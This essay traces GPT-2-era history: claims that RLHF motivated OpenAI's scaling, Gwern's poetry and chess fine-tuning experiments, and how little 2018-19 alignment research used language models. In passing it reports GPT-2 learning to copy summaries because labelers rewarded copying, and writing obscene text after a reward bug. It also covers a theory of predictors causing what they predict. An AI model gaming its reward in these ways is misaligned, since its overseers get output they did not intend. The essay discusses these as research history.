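Dario Amodei led the safety team at OpenAI and co-wrote both this paper and the GPT-2 paper. He later left to co-found Anthropic. In a recorded conversation with his co-founders, he said that the "whole reason" for scaling up the models was that earlier ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". If he is right, a safety project was an important reason OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3.

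Leon Lang drew attention to the remark in a note, which the *‘GPT-2’ directory* on Gwern's website lists under 2025 as "RLHF As Motivation for OpenAI Scaling GPT-2". Lang had heard the same thing from an OpenAI employee but had not been sure it was true, and thought the conversation seemed to confirm it.

The documents from 2019 support part of the claim. Irving and Askell wrote that AI systems were too weak for debate in ordinary language, and Ziegler and colleagues said much the same about language models. Researchers who wanted to test these ideas therefore had a good reason to want more capable models. Amodei, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, three of the preference paper's eight authors, also co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Tom Brown, another of its authors, was later first author of the GPT-3 paper.

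"The whole reason" is probably too strong, though. The GPT-2 paper presented the model as a way to learn many tasks without labelled examples, a goal that would appeal to researchers with no interest in safety. In the same conversation, Amodei's co-founder Chris Olah said that scaling was also partly a way to forecast AI trends, which the safety team thought would help people take AI and safety seriously, and Amodei agreed. The preference paper also attributed its disappointing summaries to poor data, without saying that GPT-2 was too small. Amodei was speaking several years later, when his company built large models and described itself as focused on safety, so he had some interest in presenting scaling and safety as one project.

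Critics have reason for concern even if safety was only one of several motives. The safety team wanted to know what larger models could do, and had to build them to find out. A reader of Lang's note called this possibly "the most dramatic example ever of forecasting affecting the outcome". The same reader worried that safety researchers who design tests of AI capabilities may now be speeding up development in a similar way.

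Another criticism is that RLHF itself removed a major obstacle to the commercial use of language models. GPT-2 would continue any text, but a company selling an assistant needs it to follow instructions and avoid offending customers. One critic made this argument in a discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a later essay in which Christiano looked back on the work. The critic said that earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said controversial things, and thought that preventing this with ordinary training examples would have been much harder. On this view, safety researchers had helped make language models profitable, and the profits would pay for still larger ones.

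Christiano answered that he had worked on RLHF to encourage research on its shortcomings. He was most interested in cases where people can't judge a system's output well, but most machine-learning researchers did not care about this, and the more advanced methods also required learning from expensive human judgements. He thought that getting the simple version to work would make the harder problems easier to study. The copied summaries are a fair example, since the model learned this behaviour from human judges' mistakes.

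Christiano also thought that other people would have used reinforcement learning on language models anyway. One critic had suggested that, without his work, developers might have kept to prompting pure text predictors, which many people on LessWrong had hoped would be safer. Christiano replied that this was never remotely plausible, based on his conversations with people at OpenAI before he began the work.

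The related work cited in the 2019 paper supports him on this point. Several groups had already used reinforcement learning to improve translations and summaries, and Jaques and colleagues had trained dialogue systems on signs of what people liked. Böhm and colleagues were working on almost the same idea at the same time as OpenAI, learning a reward from human judgements of summaries. The method would very likely have existed without OpenAI's safety team, although perhaps later and on smaller models.

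Scaling is harder to judge. NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters by August 2019, so other companies were building larger models too, probably for reasons other than debate or amplification. But GPT-3, which OpenAI announced only nine months later, was about 20 times larger. If safety was a large part of the reason for that jump, the team probably hastened the arrival of the systems it was worried about, while gaining an earlier chance to study how to control them. Ziegler and colleagues had at least been open about this, writing that learning from human judgements of language was important "both from a capability and safety perspective".

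## Experiments by Gwern and other independent writers

OpenAI's preference experiment needed paid labelers and a research team, but the public versions of GPT-2 let people try simpler experiments on their own. Bloggers and forum writers began as soon as the 124M model came out. Gwern Branwen was the most persistent. He retrained GPT-2 on poetry, then worked with Shawn Presser on folk music and chess.

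These tests were informal, and the person running the model usually also judged the results. But they provided some evidence on questions that others had mostly argued about, such as whether a program that has never heard speech can write in metre.

### Training and sampling on one graphics card

People who fine-tuned GPT-2 at home started from the published parameters and trained the model further on a narrower collection of text. The model had already learned English, so this took far less computation than the original training.

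OpenAI had published no code for fine-tuning and, according to Gwern's *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, declined to provide any when asked. A programmer called nshepperd wrote some, and Gwern ran it on an Nvidia 1080 Ti, a graphics card for video games, which could handle two passages at a time with the smallest model. The 355M and 774M models barely fitted on cards that ordinary people owned, and the 1.5B model did not fit on his.

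The next step is sampling, or drawing tokens according to the network's probabilities, which the user can change first. The main setting is the temperature, T, which turns each probability pᵢ into:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest words, and higher ones make all the words more nearly equal. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens, as in the 40-token method from OpenAI's detector tests. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With invented numbers, the choice of a word to follow "The moon is" might look like this:

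| Next word | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright | 45% | 53% | 62% | 60% | 50% |
| low | 30% | 30% | 28% | 40% | 33% |
| cold | 15% | 11% | 7% | 0% | 17% |
| cheese | 10% | 6% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Most people used a sampling temperature of 0.7 for prose. Gwern found that this setting produced too many repeated lines in poetry and that 0.9 to 1 worked much better. Someone who kept it at 0.7 could easily have blamed the model for the repetition.

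### Gwern's poetry models

Gwern's first training text was a collection of about three million lines of verse, or 22 million words, that Allison Parrish had assembled from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old books. The collection had no authors' names or titles, included some prose prefaces and notes, and contained almost nothing written after the 1920s.

After an hour or two of training in March 2019, the 124M model was writing lines that looked like verse but made little sense. Its average loss was about 3.6, a perplexity of about 37. After a night of training, the loss had stuck at about 2.5. Gwern lowered the learning rate, and the loss eventually fell to about 1.95, a perplexity of about 7. The run took 72 hours, but nearly all the improvement came in the first 16. Gwern inferred that the model was too small to learn everything in the collection and that a larger one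 would do better.

Gwern then trained a second version with a number at the start of every line to identify the book it came from. This helped the model detect where one book ended and another began. It also gave the user some control, since a prompt could include the number of a particular book, such as a translation of Homer. When he did not know which number suited a poem, he gave the model the poem several times and looked at which numbers it produced.

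| Version of the 124M model | Training text | Training | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, March 2019 | Old poems | 72 hours | About 2 |
| With book numbers, March 2019 | Old poems | 31 hours | About 1.6 |
| Cleaned text, October 2019 | Old poems with breaks restored | About 30,000 steps | About 1.73 |
| Modern verse, October 2019 | Poems from the Poetry Foundation's website | About 10,000 more steps | About 0.60 |
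| Combined, October 2019 | Both collections | About 20,000 more steps | 1.61 |

The losses in this table are hard to compare. The book numbers are easy to predict, so they lower the average without improving the poetry. Gwern thought the loss on modern verse was very low because such verse is close to prose and therefore easier for GPT-2. But that collection was only 20MB, so the model may also have begun to memorise it.

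In May, Gwern trained the 355M model and judged from reading its poems that they were noticeably more coherent, especially the imitations of Dante and classical epics. In October, Presser restored the breaks between poems and stanzas in the old collection by guessing where each began. Gwern thought the 124M model, when trained on this version, wrote poems competitive with those of the 355M model. If he was right, restoring the breaks helped about as much as nearly tripling the number of parameters.

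Gwern and Presser also retrained the 1.5B model after OpenAI released it in November. They had to do this slowly on specialised chips that Google lent them. File names in the 'poetry by AI' directory on Gwern's website date the finished model to 13 December 2019.

Gwern concluded from the 2019 models that a few days of training on a graphics card could produce poems that had more consistent themes than those from his older neural networks and were "sometimes even a pleasure to read". GPT-3, a larger model, later did much better without retraining, and he added a note to the page directing readers to his GPT-3 experiments for the best machine poetry to date.

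### Copied poems

One sample from the version with book numbers rhymed so well that Gwern became suspicious. Its first twelve lines were the opening of Thomas Gray's *Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard*, with small differences in spelling. The collection contained eight copies of the poem. After a line about an owl complaining to the moon, the model stopped reproducing Gray's poem and generated new verse about the moon as a woman, in much the same style.

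Another sample reproduced 87 lines of Shelley's "To a Skylark", which appeared in the collection about twelve times. Gwern was surprised that the model could follow the poem so exactly while drawing each token at random.

Gwern did not catch every case of copying. One of his selected samples from October begins "When I am dead, my dearest, / Sing no sad songs for me". Those lines and the next, about roses, are by Christina Rossetti, but Gwern printed them as the model's work. A well-read person may recognise Gray, but nobody can check three million lines from memory, so searching the training text for each published line would have been a better safeguard.

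Copying explains only part of the output. Gwern searched the collection for phrases from the new verse that followed Gray's opening, and some did not appear there. But the most polished passages are the most likely to be copies and also the most likely to impress someone choosing samples.

### How much selection lay behind the samples

Gwern generated 1,000 samples from each of the two March models and published them all. For the version with book numbers, he read the first hundred and picked out about ten as the best. He thought the top 1% would probably be quite good, especially with light editing, but that finding many of them would take a lot of reading.

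Other people reported similar rates. The Combed Thunderclap (2020), a blog whose writer had fine-tuned the 355M model on traditional poetry, estimated that decent snippets made up probably 5% to 10% of the output. The writer also advised trying different prompts. Both figures are personal judgements, but they suggest that readers of published samples saw a small part of what the models wrote.

"One in ten" also understates the selection, because a sample could run to about a hundred lines and Gwern often quoted only a passage from it. As a hypothetical example, if one stanza in a hundred were good and each sample had 20 stanzas, a thousand samples would contain about 200 good stanzas, more than enough for an impressive web page. Bloggers who chose their favourites from his page added another round of selection.

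Gwern gave his selection rate and published the rest of the output for anyone to check, so his selecting was not dishonest. It was also a practical way to work. Boing Boing suggested a partnership in which the model wrote a great deal and a person kept the "happy accidents". In *OSUN The Poetry Machine*, Yudhanjaya described fine-tuning the smallest model on poetry in April 2019 and turning it into an Instagram poet with its own persona and photographs he edited to match the poems. Readers of such work are judging a person's taste as well as the model's output.

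### Metre and rhyme

Scott Alexander had already tried to generate poetry with the public model and found that it could not produce rhyme or metre. He assumed that this limit was fundamental, because a program that had never heard sound could not work out rhythm from strings of letters. In his Slate Star Codex post *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry*, he admitted that he was wrong. Gwern's retrained model wrote passages in iambic pentameter, lines of ten syllables with every second one stressed, such as "Thou know'st how Menoetiades the swift".

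The retrained model had the same size and design as the one that had failed, which had not been trained on enough poetry. This matters for interpreting the tests people were running on GPT-2 in those months. A bad sample shows only that the model did not do something with that training, prompt and settings, while a good one shows that it can, provided the sample is neither copied nor a fluke.

Alexander thought the retrained model could rhyme but lacked "the will to rhyme". When given verse by Alexander Pope, who wrote in strict rhyming couplets, it would produce one good couplet, and then the verse would gradually get worse. In one sample it lost the rhyme after two lines, then the metre, and finally invented words such as "Wholubil". Another sample ended by repeating "as well" dozens of times.

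Alexander asked his readers why the first two lines were always the best. One suggested that errors compound, since each line the model writes becomes part of the prompt for the next. If each line has a 90% chance of staying on course, ten in a row will do so only about 35% of the time. Gwern blamed the training text, because the entries for Pope included a lot of title pages and prose footnotes. That probably made the Pope samples worse, but Alexander had seen the same decline in the public model, which had not been trained on that collection. Compounding errors therefore seem to explain more of the decline.

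Another reader got around the problem by going back to the previous line and running the model again whenever it wrote a bad one. He used this method to extend the list of animals in Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Chinese encyclopedia. The text stayed readable and the entries were entertaining, but the list had no overall plan, and its numbering jumped from 17 back to 14 and from 15 to 21.

Fine-tuning could also remove abilities. The original 124M model wrote lively continuations of Allen Ginsberg's "Howl", a 1950s poem in long unrhymed lines. After the model was fine-tuned on old verse, its continuations showed little of the poem's style or vocabulary. Gwern concluded that fine-tuning had erased whatever the model had used to write the earlier continuations.

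### Mistaking Tennyson for a machine

Alexander ended his selection with nine lines from Tennyson's "Ulysses" and only afterwards revealed that they were real. He called them a placebo to test whether genuine poetry seems fake to someone who thinks a program wrote it. He admitted that he would have skimmed the passage and assumed it contained mistakes, including "gloom" as a verb and a puzzling mention of foreheads.

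At least one reader of the blog was completely fooled and had expected someone to cite the foreheads as proof that the AI did not understand what it was writing. Another reader, on Reddit, reported the same reaction after skimming, but found on closer reading that Tennyson was expressing a single thought in a complicated way. They could find nothing like that in GPT-2's verse.

The trick shows that expectation affects how people read, but it is a poor measure of the model's skill, because Alexander had told readers that the poems were by a machine and had included only one human poem. Several readers asked for a quiz that mixed human and machine poems without labels, preferably using human poems that few people would recognise.

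The discussion that followed was in some ways a better test. Readers made sense of Tennyson's strange line by working out that his sailors had met both thunder and sunshine with free hearts and free foreheads. When they looked closely at GPT-2's poems, they mostly had to supply the meaning themselves. One Reddit user read the poems as the thoughts of a conscious program shut in a box and found lines that seemed to express envy of the human senses. The user called part of this interpretation crackpot, but it was easy to construct because readers expect poetry to be obscure and look for meaning in it.

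Gwern had similarly argued that poetry suited the model because people do not necessarily expect a poem to make sense or follow ordinary grammar, and because sound can matter as much as meaning. Other commenters thought a long narrative poem would be much harder, since the model would have to keep the same main character throughout.

### Likely text and good text

A reader of Alexander's post asked for GPT-2's ten favourite poems. Gwern answered that the model could estimate only how likely a poem was, not whether it was a "favorite" or the "best". At most, it could find the ten poems to which it assigned the highest probability, which would be the most typical ones. He pointed out that Paul Christiano's method of learning from human preferences would answer the question more directly. A reward model could score every poem in the collection, and the ten with the highest scores would be the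 ones it predicted people would like most.

Gwern also proposed a way to make selecting poems easier by recording which generated poems a person kept or rejected, then training GPT-2 to predict those choices. The trained model could sort new poems so that the person read the most promising first, and each new decision would provide more training data.

Gwern and Presser had also trained GPT-2 on folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents music as text that a language model can learn. Gwern later applied preference learning to both music and poetry. In October 2019, he kept using the 124M model for the cleaned poems, although the 355M version was available, so that the result would work with his preference-learning experiment. He thought the combined poetry model would be a good starting point for that experiment.

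### Two small experiments on LessWrong

*Two Small Experiments on GPT-2*, a post that prompted one of the LessWrong arguments about whether language models were dangerous, used the smallest GPT-2 model without retraining it. The first experiment tested whether the model could tell good things from bad. The writer took nouns such as "humour" and "corruption" from a published list that marks words as positive or negative. Each prompt contained 20 questions of the form "Is a … good?", half answered yes and half answered no, followed by one unanswered question. GPT-2 then supplied the next word.

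The model answered "No" 37 times out of 40, and its answers were no better than chance. The writer concluded that the model could not do the task. That conclusion is fair for that prompt, but 40 questions are too few to rule out a weak ability. Someone guessing between two equally common answers will usually get 14 to 26 right, and a model that was right 60% of the time would average 24, which is within that range.

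The strong preference for "No" may also have hidden differences in the probability of "Yes" from one noun to another. A model could give "Yes" a higher probability for humour than for corruption and still answer "No" to both. The writer could have checked this by looking at the probabilities instead of the answers. OpenAI's film-review test of the original GPT had compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, and the model did well, though the tests are not equivalent because whole sentences give more clues than single nouns.

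Much later, a commenter reported that GPT-2 made only a couple of mistakes in a similar experiment. It seemed to do better when the prompt marked each part of the problem. The comment did not give the number of trials, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that the first prompt was at fault.

The second experiment was about "Howl", in which line after line begins with the name Moloch. GPT-2 continued the poem in the same pattern, and the writer wanted to know whether it had picked this up from the prompt or remembered it from training. To find out, the writer changed "Moloch" to the meaningless "Lomoch":

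| Prompt | What GPT-2 wrote |
|---|---|
| Lines from "Howl" | More lines in the "Moloch" pattern |
| GPT-2's own continuation of "Howl" | More lines in the pattern |
| Lines from "Howl" with "Lomoch" | More text like "Howl" |
| GPT-2's own continuation with "Lomoch" | Unrelated text without the pattern |

Only the last prompt contained neither Ginsberg's words nor the name Moloch. The writer concluded that GPT-2 had learned the pattern in training, probably from "Howl" itself, and produced it only when something in the prompt was a strong enough cue. The design was clever because it changed one thing at a time. The result fits Gwern's later finding that fine-tuning on old poems destroyed the model's ability to imitate "Howl".

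One commenter, who had sometimes needed five attempts to get a result worth keeping, asked how many times the writer had tried each prompt. The writer agreed that the experiment needed more runs and other invented names to make sure the result was not noise. For example, if GPT-2 dropped the pattern by chance in three runs out of ten, a single failure would mean little.

Even if the result is right for "Howl", it doesn't show that GPT-2 never picks up a pattern from its prompt. Gwern's models did this constantly, which often made their output worse. One sample repeated a line about the Emperor Wu more than twenty times, occasionally changing "majestical" to "rapacious". A fairer test would have used a new poem with a pattern not already on the internet.

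The same commenter thought the small model was good at recognizing genre. It did well when a prompt resembled a familiar kind of text and badly otherwise. As a joke, the commenter had tried to give it a Turing test by asking its name, and one reply looked like a post from a role-playing forum. This helps to explain why short questions were a poor way to test GPT-2's abilities. A question on its own could come from an exam, a game or an argument, so the model had little to indicate which kind of text it was continuing.

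### Chess

People record each move in a chess game as a short string, such as "e2e4" for a pawn moving two squares or "Nb7" for a knight moving to b7. A language model can learn to continue these records as it continues sentences. Alexander suggested training GPT-2 on the games of chess masters, and Gwern passed the idea to Presser, who had a version of the 1.5B model playing within a week.

On 1 January 2020, Presser reported that after an hour of training the model was "pretty good at opening theory", the standard first moves in chess. Longer games tended to fail around move 11, when the model tried an illegal move. This would be expected if it had mostly memorized openings, because most games soon reach positions that are not in the training data. There are 400 possible games after each player has moved once, but more than 119 million after three moves each.

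Alexander then played a full game against it and narrowly won, as he described in Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020). GPT-2 lost its queen for no reason, and he soon lost a rook in the same way. He plays about once every two years and could barely read the board, which was made of typed characters. The game suggests that the model could do more than repeat openings, but one close game against a weak player is a poor measure of its skill.

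A LessWrong commenter was unimpressed that GPT-2 could learn chess. He argued that any network with enough parameters can learn almost anything given data in the right form, and that much smaller ones had already learned chess. He thought the result was worthless if a conventional chess program needed only minutes of training to beat GPT-2 in 99% of games. GPT-2 was a bad choice for building a chess program, and although his figures were hypothetical, he was right that people should compare a new method with existing ones on both accuracy and training time.

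Other people were interested in how far a program could get by predicting text. GPT-2's design could be used to write verse, compose tunes and play some chess, even though it had no built-in board, rules or instruction to win. Alexander wrote that he still did not know how impressed to be. Calling it "the same AI" was a slight exaggeration, because a separate copy was trained for each skill. The experiments therefore showed that the method was flexible, but did not show that one model had many abilities.

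A stronger example came in 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that people on the internet had quickly discovered it could play chess at roughly the level of a skilled human, although OpenAI had designed it to write English. Unlike Presser's GPT-2, it did not have to be retrained on chess. But OpenAI had not published the training data, so outsiders could not tell how many recorded games it contained.

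## How little alignment research used language models before GPT-3

Alignment researchers published hundreds of articles in 2018 and 2019, but apart from OpenAI's preference experiment, very few seem to have involved training or testing a language model. Much of the rest was about agents, either programs trained by reinforcement learning or idealised agents studied only in theory. The gap looks larger or smaller depending on what counts as work on language models.

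### Counting the research of 2018 and 2019

The most useful source for a count is Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which he published in early 2020. Shah had perhaps 500 articles to choose from, mostly from 2019, and linked to more than 300. He often gave an article only a sentence or part of one, so it is easier to count passages than articles. His discussion of technical alignment, from inner optimizers to decision theory, has 27 passages with their own headings:

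| What the passage contains | Passages out of 27 |
|---|---|
| The word "agent" or "agency" | 15 |
| Reinforcement learning, by name | 7 |
| A clear reference to training a language model | 1 |
| GPT-2, by name | 0 |

The one clear reference is an item in a list of ways to learn what people want: "Learning preferences for natural language (rather than the standard RL [reinforcement learning] setup)". This almost certainly refers to OpenAI's experiment. Shah also mentioned that researchers had tested debate on question answering, which may have involved a language model too.

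Shah mentioned GPT-2 twice outside the technical part, first when discussing whether AI would improve suddenly once it reached human level. Some people expected a jump because humans became the dominant species quickly, by evolutionary standards, once they could learn from one another's culture, and AI systems might do the same. Shah pointed out that the argument could also support the opposite conclusion, because GPT-2 already learned from human culture, in a sense, and no jump had followed.

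The second mention was in a list of recent progress in AI. Shah put six results under reinforcement learning, including a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota, a robot hand that could sometimes solve a Rubik's cube, and AlphaStar. He put four under deep learning, and one of these covered GPT-2 and two other language models, which he called "eerily good at capturing language". He had deliberately favoured results that relied on a lot of computing power, as GPT-2 did.

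These counts are crude. A passage counts once whether it links to two articles or twenty, and the word "agent" can appear in a passage that is mainly about something else. Shah also wrote that he had barely covered some areas, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network), because he did not follow them closely. His own field may have influenced his choices. In *What's Been Happening in AI Alignment*, a talk based on the review, he said his research was about deep reinforcement learning in environments that involve people. A count based on the spreadsheet of every Alignment Newsletter summary could be more reliable, although Shah wrote most of those too.

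MIRI's March 2019 newsletter put GPT-2 first under "News and links". The same issue listed a paper on embedded agency, four new research posts with titles such as "Pavlov Generalizes", and eight pieces on recent alignment ideas from various researchers. Judging by their titles, none of these 13 pieces was about a language model. This is a small sample, and the issue came out only a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, too soon for most researchers to have finished anything about it, but it shows what they were already working on.

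### Work the count misses

OpenAI's safety staff were the main exception. Besides the preference experiment, they wrote about debates in ordinary language, and several of them helped build GPT-2. Ought, a research organisation in San Francisco, was testing Christiano's idea of splitting hard questions into easier ones. It mostly used people to answer the smaller questions but also tried using GPT-2.

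These counts exclude unpublished work. MIRI had been keeping most of its results private since November 2018, and companies do not publish everything they try. MIRI's published work gives little reason to suspect that it was privately researching language models, but cannot rule this out.

The count also changes if it includes theory. Five of Shah's 27 passages are about amplification, debate and the trees of human advisers behind them, all of which depend on questions and answers. A sixth is about oracles, hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions or make predictions. Adding these six to the one clear reference gives seven passages, the same number as mention reinforcement learning by name.

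The work on oracles came closest to the forum arguments about GPT-2. Shah described the danger of self-fulfilling predictions, which Byrnes and Demski had discussed. One proposed solution was a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody acted on its prediction. Suppose a system predicts each morning whether a bank will fail. On a few days chosen at random, its operators leave the prediction unread and later train the system on the outcome. On all other days they read the prediction but do not train on the outcome. An alarming prediction can then start a panic only on days that do not affect the training, so training does not reward the system for causing one.

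This was serious thinking about how a pure predictor could go wrong, but it didn't require running a language model. The theory concerned an ideal predictor that might exist one day, rather than the error-prone model that people could download in 2019. The strict count of one passage therefore better measures how much researchers used language models, while the broader count of seven better measures how much they thought about related questions.

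### Dangerous AI as an agent with goals

The most direct explanation is that researchers expected dangerous AI to be an agent. At the start of the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah set out the usual argument that a powerful AI system would not let others trick it out of its resources, so it would have to behave like a utility maximizer, which could pursue its goal in dangerous ways.

The first step relies on a Dutch book, a set of deals that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one they like better. If they start with tea, they will pay to swap it for juice, then for coffee, and then for tea again, which leaves them with the drink they started with and three fewer pennies. According to a family of theorems, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way acts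 as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

Shah did not think this proved that an AI system would have goals. Every behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can be anything. GPT-2, for example, maximizes a function that gives 1 point to whatever word it writes and 0 to every other word, but we can't tell from this whether it is dangerous. Shah thought the expectation of goal-directed AI instead rested on intuition and conceptual arguments, though he found these strong.

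Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also questioned the usual picture. In a long report in January 2019, he proposed that people would build many specialised AI services instead of a single general agent. As Shah summarised it, the debate that followed was mostly about whether separate services could compete with one integrated system, even though language models might have seemed an obvious example to study.

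What people wrote at the time supports this explanation well. Richard Ngo's list of arguments for caring about AI safety began with the danger of utility maximizers, and people in the first LessWrong thread about GPT-2 valued language models for avoiding it. A researcher who believed the danger came from goals would have had little reason to look for it in a program that had no goals.

### Games as the frontier

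Researchers may also have followed the most impressive systems of the time, which mostly played games. Shah's list of six results under reinforcement learning fits this, as do figures on computing power in Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion calculations per second for a day. Nearly three years earlier, in 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had used about half as much, 1,860 by OpenAI's estimate.

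Branwen also recalled that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Branwen wrote that learning from raw data had long been one of the weakest areas of deep learning and had held back progress elsewhere, including in reinforcement learning. A researcher in 2018 could have agreed with LeCun and still have found that most of the exciting results came from reinforcement learning.

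After February 2019, lack of awareness is a weaker explanation for why so little alignment research used language models. GPT-2 was famous by then, and people in the field had clearly noticed it. Shah praised in his newsletter how well it kept track of things mentioned much earlier in a text. Existing habits probably mattered more, since alignment researchers' experiments, software and mathematics were all designed for agents that receive rewards.

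### Access and cost

Another possible reason is that the best language models were expensive to train from scratch, and OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months.

But researchers could use the small GPT-2 from February 2019, as hobbyists did. Even the model in OpenAI's own experiment on human preferences was public by the time the paper appeared.

Later events are stronger evidence against this explanation. Branwen cited an estimate that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and OpenAI offered only limited access to it through its own service. Outsiders could do less with GPT-3 than with GPT-2, yet research on the safety of language models grew quickly. Access affected which experiments people could run, but it seems to have had little effect on their interest.

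### What GPT-2 was too weak to show

GPT-2 may have been too weak to have the problems that interested alignment researchers, and some researchers wrote this at the time. OpenAI's safety researchers gave it as their reason for putting off debate between language models. Dario Amodei has given a consistent account of why OpenAI scaled up its models, but he gave it several years later, when it was well known what larger models could do.

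GPT-3 could often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen called this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and suggested that the 1.5B version of GPT-2 had been too small for it or had not trained on enough data. Meta-learning matters for alignment because the theory of inner optimizers concerns networks that run a search or learning process of their own. A model that shows no sign of such a process is poorly suited to studying what objective the process might have. GPT-3 gave researchers something closer to what the theory described, though its ability to meta-learn is not evidence that it had goals.

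However, GPT-2 was capable enough to show more ordinary failures. It learned to copy sentences because busy labelers rewarded copying, and it wrote obscene fiction after a bug reversed its reward. In both cases, the system optimized for something its designers did not want, a central worry in alignment.

The weakness of language models also cannot explain why researchers preferred reinforcement learning agents, because many of those agents were even weaker. Researchers studied programs that moved around small grids and avoided breaking vases. Nobody thought these programs were close to intelligent, but they were useful because they had actions, rewards and side effects, like the agents in the theory. GPT-2 contained far more knowledge about the world but was harder to connect to the theory, so the explanation based on weakness depends partly on the expectation that dangerous AI would be an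 agent.

### An objection from a reader

One commenter on the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* was surprised by "how little attention supervised learning has received in AI alignment circles". Supervised learning trains a system on examples labelled with the right answers. The commenter thought it was by far the most common way of teaching existing systems about human values, while alignment researchers wrote much more about inferring a person's goals from their behaviour.

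The reply was that supervised learning can produce a system that performs about as well as a person, but that doing better than a person is hard. Supervised learning might still help if people are better at recognising good results than at producing them. One system could learn to judge results as a person would, and a second could search for results that the first scores highly. OpenAI's reward model worked on this principle.

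Another objection was that labelling everything people care about would cost too much. The reader answered that the cost would fall before anyone built AGI, because systems would learn most of what they needed from unlabelled data. People would have to label only enough examples to pick out human values from everything else the system had learned. In another comment on the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, the reader suggested persuading DeepMind and OpenAI to shift resources from deep reinforcement learning to methods that need fewer examples.

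OpenAI's preference experiment had given this view mixed support. A few thousand human choices were enough to train GPT-2 to write cheerful fiction. But needing fewer labels does not help if people give the wrong ones, and many more choices about summaries had mostly taught the model to copy.

### Gwern's charge that researchers failed to update

Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The hypothesis is that simple neural networks will become generally intelligent, without any special design, if they are large enough and learn from enough varied data. A few researchers had believed this for decades. Branwen thought GPT-3 was strong evidence for it, because performance had kept improving with little changed except the model's size.

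Branwen's explanation began with the idea that neural networks are "lazy" and learn shortcuts first. For example, a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, which a network might memorise in about the space it would need to store a general rule for addition. For numbers up to 999, the table has a million entries, while the rule stays the same size. A small network trained on little arithmetic will therefore do well enough by memorising. If a large network is trained on enough sums, memorising them all takes too much space, and the simplest way to predict the next digit is to learn to add. Branwen thought abilities such as learning from examples might appear in the same way. He was offering a proposal, and he acknowledged that researchers still disagreed about why larger networks do so well.

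He also relied on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's loss falls as it grows. In a simple form, for a model with N parameters:

loss = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training models of different sizes. If b were 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, every tenfold increase in parameters would multiply the loss by about 0.89, whether from 100 million to 1 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. GPT-3's results continued the trend from smaller models.

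Based on these results, he complained that AI researchers did not learn from their failed predictions. He also thought their reassurances about risk were meaningless, because they would have said the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.

Branwen was writing about AI researchers in general, and the charge fits alignment researchers less well. Shah took GPT-2 as support for scaling within weeks of the announcement. In early 2020, before GPT-3, he answered people who thought neural networks would always lack something essential, such as causal reasoning. He argued that some network could probably have any such property, and that the real questions were how large it had to be and how long training would take to find it. This is close to Branwen's position.

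Shah used GPT-2 and the growth in computing power mainly as evidence about how suddenly AI might improve, and the technical research he reviewed mostly stayed the same. This was partly because a research project can easily take a year, and his review covered less than a year after GPT-2's release. Still, anyone who expected large predictors to become generally capable had a good reason to start experimenting with small ones, but few people outside OpenAI did.

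Branwen admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him, which also makes it harder to blame people for what they missed in 2019. He had concluded from several other large language models that the improvements were already slowing and that going much beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. He could not have predicted meta-learning from scaling laws either, since they predict a model's average loss but not which abilities will come with it.

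In May 2022 he returned to the subject in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He recalled that people had greeted the GPT-3 paper with "much scoffing" and had thought it absurd to train such a large model for modest benchmark gains. Within six months, he wrote, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. If he was right, that is a reason to trust documents from 2019 over later memories of what people believed then.

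He still called scaling "a minority paradigm" in 2022, although Google, DeepMind and Facebook were building very large models. He also expected these companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. They rushed to offer that access after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in a later note he called his expectation his most important wrong prediction.

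### Research after GPT-3

Work on language models expanded after GPT-3 became available. *Key Papers in Language Model Safety*, a guide on the EA Forum, called it one of the fastest growing subfields of AI safety. The guide summarised a few dozen papers on subjects such as truthfulness, persuasion and machine ethics. It covered only part of the subfield, leaving out interpretability, bias and agents that make decisions. In early 2020, Shah had covered the experiments on learning human preferences about language in only part of one line.

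By September 2023, there was enough research on aligning language models to warrant a survey. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin et al., 2023) reviewed methods for aligning models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. All nine researchers worked at Tianjin University in China, whereas a small group of Californian and British organisations had published much of the earlier work. The survey covered only language models, so it does not show what share of all alignment research was about them. Shen and colleagues hoped to bring alignment researchers together with the people making language models more capable, two groups that had overlapped in 2019 at OpenAI and in few other places.
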